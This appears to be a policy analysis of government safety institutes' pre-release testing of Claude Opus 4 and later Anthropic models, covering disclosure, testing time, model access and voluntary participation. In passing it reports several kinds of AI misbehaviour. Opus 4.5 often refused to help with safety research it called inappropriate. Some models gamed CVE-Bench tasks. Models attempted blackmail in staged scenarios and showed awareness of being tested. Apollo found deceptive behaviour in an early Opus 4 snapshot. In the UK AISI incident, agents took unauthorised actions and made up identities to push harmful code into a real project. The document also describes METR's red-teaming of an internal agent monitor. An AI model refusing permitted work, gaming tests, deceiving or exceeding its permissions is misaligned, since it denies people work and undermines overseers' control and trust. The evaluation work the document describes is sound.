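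Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old test records for solutions that defeated the purpose of the test. Across all models, they found such solutions in at least 4.8% of the records for CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, compared with 0.3% for Cybench. In the full write-up, CAISI names Opus 4 among the models that produced the required effect without exploiting the intended vulnerability. CAISI found no case of Opus 4 solving a Cybench challenge with an answer from the internet.

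Opus 4's CVE-Bench score of 66.7% may therefore be somewhat too high. The review covered 15 CVE-Bench tasks, and if the published score is based on the same 15, each task is worth 6.7 points. One faulty task would then matter much more than Opus 4's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5, but it wouldn't erase the lead over the Chinese models.

Later models have scored far higher. *CyberEvolver* (2026) cites a 90% result from February 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 tasks from the original public CVE-Bench.

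### The decision

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote up the findings, which a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised. Both teams' work went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision. Anthropic lists four kinds of evidence it gathered: automated evaluations, uplift trials, expert red teaming by third parties and "third-party assessments". It then consulted unnamed outside experts on the final results.

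Anthropic cited the near miss in the acquisition trial, the virology scores and what the red-teamers had seen as reasons for its precautionary choice of ASL-3 for Opus 4. It called the measure "provisional". In its account of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed them and might return to ASL-2 if the model did not.

The same account shows that Anthropic partly made the choice before anyone had results for the finished model. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. Anthropic wanted to have them in place before a model required them and to start improving them through use.

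Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Its uplift in the trial was only slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7's 1.53 times, and Deloitte's red-teamers found the two models similar. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. It planned more testing but did not expect the outcome to change. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differed little in cybersecurity and had the same score on Cybench.

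None of this shows whether the institutes' findings changed anything. The specific results that Anthropic cites for its decision come from its own tests and its contractors. Anthropic had already planned to use ASL-3 for its next top model, so an alarming result from the institutes on biological weapons could have supported a step it was already taking, and a reassuring one would not necessarily have changed the plan. Evidence from the institutes that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 could have made a visible difference, because Anthropic's policy required it to rule out that need before release. Anthropic did so, which suggests that the institutes probably gave it no evidence for ASL-4 that it found convincing.

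## How the arrangement was judged

Few people have publicly assessed the government tests of Claude Opus 4. Early commentary on the system card mostly discussed the choice of ASL-3 and the model's behaviour in staged scenarios, such as its attempts at blackmail. The most specific assessment comes from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grades AI developers on how much they disclose. Nearly all the other criticism concerns outside testing in general. Much of it dates from 2026, when the institutes were testing far more capable models, so it applies to Opus 4 only where the testing arrangements were similar.

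### Can a reader check a test without its findings?

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* is part of the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers 0 or 1 on each of many indicators. Anthropic scored 0 on the indicator for outside testing before release. It had named its testers, including both institutes, but had not disclosed the terms on which they worked. The graders wanted to know, for example, who controls publication of the results and whether either side pays the other. Anthropic scored 1 on a neighbouring indicator, which only requires a developer to disclose who evaluated the model's risks.

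A developer can earn the point Anthropic missed without publishing any findings. In CRFM's three-sentence sample answer, the developer names METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, explains that METR controls the release of its results but must show them to the developer first, and states that neither side pays the other. Secrecy about weapons can't explain why Anthropic left out this kind of information. However, the score of zero covers all of Anthropic's outside testers together, so it isn't specific to the institutes.

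CRFM also noted that, for chemical risks, Anthropic mentions some safeguards and the institutes' analysis but gives no results from before and after the safeguards. It made the same remark about radiological and nuclear risks, but otherwise gave Anthropic credit for showing how well its safeguards work.

Anthropic told CRFM that it keeps some of its own tests private because publishing them could create safety risks and because the questions could end up in a model's training data, which would spoil the test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* accepts the safety concern, since detailed records of a test can reveal information about particular pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards. But it also points to reporting templates that let developers describe their tests more thoroughly without publishing anything dangerous.

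The security argument for withholding details is strong for test questions and transcripts. It is much weaker for the length of the testing, the version of the model, or a general conclusion about cyber or autonomy risks. It has limits even for biology, since Anthropic published its own biological scores in the same card and evidently did not consider scores in themselves too dangerous to release.

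Anthropic published at least one unwelcome outside finding in the card. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early snapshot of Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic replied that the behaviour Apollo saw came largely from a flaw, not yet fixed in that snapshot, that made the model too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that Apollo's scenarios were somewhat artificial. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, but it judged from similar scenarios of its own that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

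A reader can disagree with that answer and think Anthropic should have had Apollo repeat its tests before the release. The system card doesn't report the institutes' findings, so there is no similar judgment to dispute in their case. The Apollo episode does make it less likely that Anthropic was simply hiding bad findings by the institutes, since a company that publishes "do not deploy" advice has little obvious reason to suppress milder criticism. The omission may be due more to the institutes' own confidentiality, but that is a guess, and Anthropic could have settled the question with a sentence about the terms of the testing.

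*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options for publishing the results of an outside assessment: no information, a statement that it took place, a summary report, or a detailed report. The options were meant for a more intrusive kind of assessment, but they fit here too. Section 7.5 of the Opus 4 card is little more than a statement that the testing took place. Charnock and colleagues favour detailed reports, from which the developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. The evaluator would say whether any removal matters to the conclusions. This seems well suited to CBRN testing, because readers would learn whether the removed information was important without learning what it was.

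### What the later cards disclose

Anthropic's practice changed over the following months, though not in a straight line.

| Model | Government tests before release | Time stated | Findings in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Both institutes, jointly | None | None |
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | No new ones | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI, on sabotage of safety research | 8 days | A summary by the institute |
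| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI, on biological threats | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | None |

For Opus 4.1, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the model was only an incremental improvement, so the company arranged no new pre-deployment evaluations with governments. It wrote that the institutes' assessments of Opus 4 "remain relevant" to the newer model. This was consistent with Anthropic's policy, which requires comprehensive testing only when a model is notably more capable than the last one tested. It also meant that Anthropic was now citing the same unpublished findings for two releases. (The institutes' work involving Opus 4.1 that Anthropic described in September 2025 presumably concerned its classifiers, not the model's capabilities.)

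In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic kept the old paragraph on third-party assessments almost word for word, including the promise of a "minimally redacted" report. It removed the word "joint", added the ASL-3 safeguards and misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions) to the list of subjects, and removed autonomous capabilities from that list.

The real change is that Anthropic prints the British institute's conclusions, in another chapter. UK AISI had tested whether an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. The institute found no sabotage, although the model often refused to help with research it described as inappropriate or concerning. The institute also counted how often the model mentioned being tested, since a model that suspects a test may behave unusually well. With reasoning on, Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%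 of cases, compared with 36.3% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning off, the figures were 12.7% and 26.5%.

UK AISI cautioned that it had tried a limited set of scenarios, that the model's awareness of being tested complicated the results, and that it had not looked at any risk other than sabotage of safety research. Anthropic then compared the conclusions with its own tests of the same snapshot, which had given a similar impression, and described how the released version differed. This account is about a page long and contains nothing that would help anyone make a weapon.

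Anthropic discloses much less in the card about the rest. CAISI examined whether Opus 4.5 could suggest accurate protocols and novel ideas for biological threats, but Anthropic doesn't report what it found. The card also includes no government results on cybersecurity or the ASL-3 safeguards. It has less information about chemistry than the earlier card. Anthropic dropped the sentence crediting the two institutes with chemical risk analysis, and says only that it relies on unnamed partners to assess chemical weapons.

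Cyber findings can be published even when they are not reassuring. In April 2026 the British institute published an evaluation of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It is unknown whether the institute's 2025 arrangement with Anthropic would have allowed a similar report on Opus 4.

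By September 2026 Anthropic was also including the kind of terms CRFM had looked for, for at least one private tester. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, had ten business days of access, and could see the model's reasoning. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. In November, METR (2026) gave the same account of its terms for Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to 23 September. Anthropic's right to edit the text is a weakness, but readers know about it.

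### Was the access deep and long enough?

*Expanding External Access* separately considers testers' access to the model, the information they have about it and the time they have to test it, because a tester can have plenty of one and too little of another. It then combines them into three levels.

At the lowest level, testers can question the model before its release. They get snapshots from different stages of training and a helpful-only version, can see the model's reasoning, and can switch the classifiers on and off. They have at least 20 business days to test. The middle level adds fine-tuning, the classifiers' responses, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. The highest level adds access to the model's inner workings, full internal reports, and more than 20 business days.

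A tester who can see the model's probabilities needs fewer attempts to learn how often it gives a dangerous answer than one who can only read its answers and may have to ask the same question many times. Deeper access can therefore partly make up for a short test.

The access that Anthropic described in September 2025 covers much of the lowest level and, because testers could see the classifiers' scores, part of the middle one. This was good access by the standards of the time, but there is no public evidence that the institutes could fine-tune Opus 4 or see its word probabilities. Anthropic was also describing tests of safeguards, so the institutes may have had less access for the capability tests in section 7.5.

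The institutes probably had less time to test Opus 4 than the 20 business days called for in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code appeared after the release of Opus 4, so Anthropic was not breaking any promise if it gave them less. Nobody has published how long they had. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the two institutes had about a week each with Opus 4.5. If the Opus 4 tests were similar, the institutes had roughly a quarter of the time in the Code. They may have had longer, as the American institute probably did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

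The paper argues that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt existing ones or repeat those that failed, and will often find only the obvious problems. A short test can therefore still show that a model is dangerous, but a clean result is weak evidence that it is safe. The tests of Opus 4.5 also came late. UK AISI began them on 13 November and needed eight days, and by 24 November Anthropic was already correcting the published card. Findings that arrive so late could perhaps delay a release, but they leave almost no time to change the model.

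Developers reasonably object that longer tests take up staff time and can delay a release. The model may change so much during 20 business days that the testers study something different from the final product. The institutes can also do more in a week than a newcomer could, because they prepare much of their work in advance.

Deeper access also carries risks, as an incident in 2026 showed. UK AISI was running cyber tests with internet access switched on and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent made up identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no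 real-world harm.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of the tests. The incident is a good reason to contain such tests better, but not to test only models with their safeguards on, since that would hide the behaviour testers need to know about.

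Charnock and colleagues complain instead that testers outside a company can't see how it supervises its own use of a model. They recommend "embedded assessments", in which evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

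For Opus 4, this matters mostly for autonomy. The institutes could measure how well the model did engineering or research tasks, but the danger from such a model inside Anthropic also depends on what the company lets it do and who monitors it. There is no sign that the institutes examined either. It would be unfair to criticize this heavily, because nobody had tried an embedded assessment by May 2025, and Anthropic's staff did not think Opus 4 could replace even a junior researcher.

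### Who decides whether a model gets tested?

One objection was that Anthropic could have chosen not to submit Opus 4 for testing. In 2025 this was mainly theoretical, because the company did submit it and the voluntary system kept growing for a while. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before releasing it on 1 September, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to TNW, which had not verified the report itself, the newspaper said no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute. British officials reportedly feared that American AI companies more widely would turn protectionist.

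The British government did not criticise Anthropic in public. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Anthropic had not answered ITPro's request for comment.

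ITPro went too far when it also called this the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, because Anthropic had arranged no new government tests for Opus 4.1 a year earlier. The Financial Times's narrower claim about a "major" model is still accurate, since Opus 4.1 was a small update.

Why Anthropic left the institute out remains unconfirmed, and the obvious explanations all have problems:

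- Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. But as Ticong points out, Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations, and the institute had still been able to test it.
- The institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests when Mythos 5.1 came out. It hadn't stopped testing altogether, though, as its work on GPT-6 Astra shows.
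- British officials, according to TNW, saw the decision as falling into line with the Trump administration. That leaves open why OpenAI, also an American company, submitted GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

Reactions depended partly on whether American testing could replace British testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. If that is right, a model that only CAISI tests gets weaker testing than Opus 4 did under the joint arrangement. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Britain should expect more such decisions, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. McBride called a British strategy that still relied on the institute in more than two years' time "unserious".

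Earlier critics saw the developer as the weak point in voluntary testing. The Mythos 5.1 episode raises the possibility that a government could be one too. The joint testing of Opus 4 depended on the goodwill of Anthropic and both governments, and any of the three could have ended it.

TNW suggested that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if the British institute got Anthropic's next model before release. The next launch came on 9 November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented findings from the institute's pre-deployment testing, and the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) describes the Mythos 5.2 in those tests as a pre-release version. By TNW's standard, Mythos 5.1 looks like an exception, although the institute is no better protected against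 missing early access again.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Some rules already go part of the way. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

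Neither rule gives CAISI or the British institute a right to test anything, and an annual audit of compliance is different from testing a particular model before its release. A right of access would not have fixed the main problem with the Opus 4 testing, because that testing did take place. A law would have changed what the public learned from it only by requiring the testers or the developer to publish at least a summary of the findings. It would also have needed to specify what happens when the testers object to a release, to ensure that the findings affected the decision.
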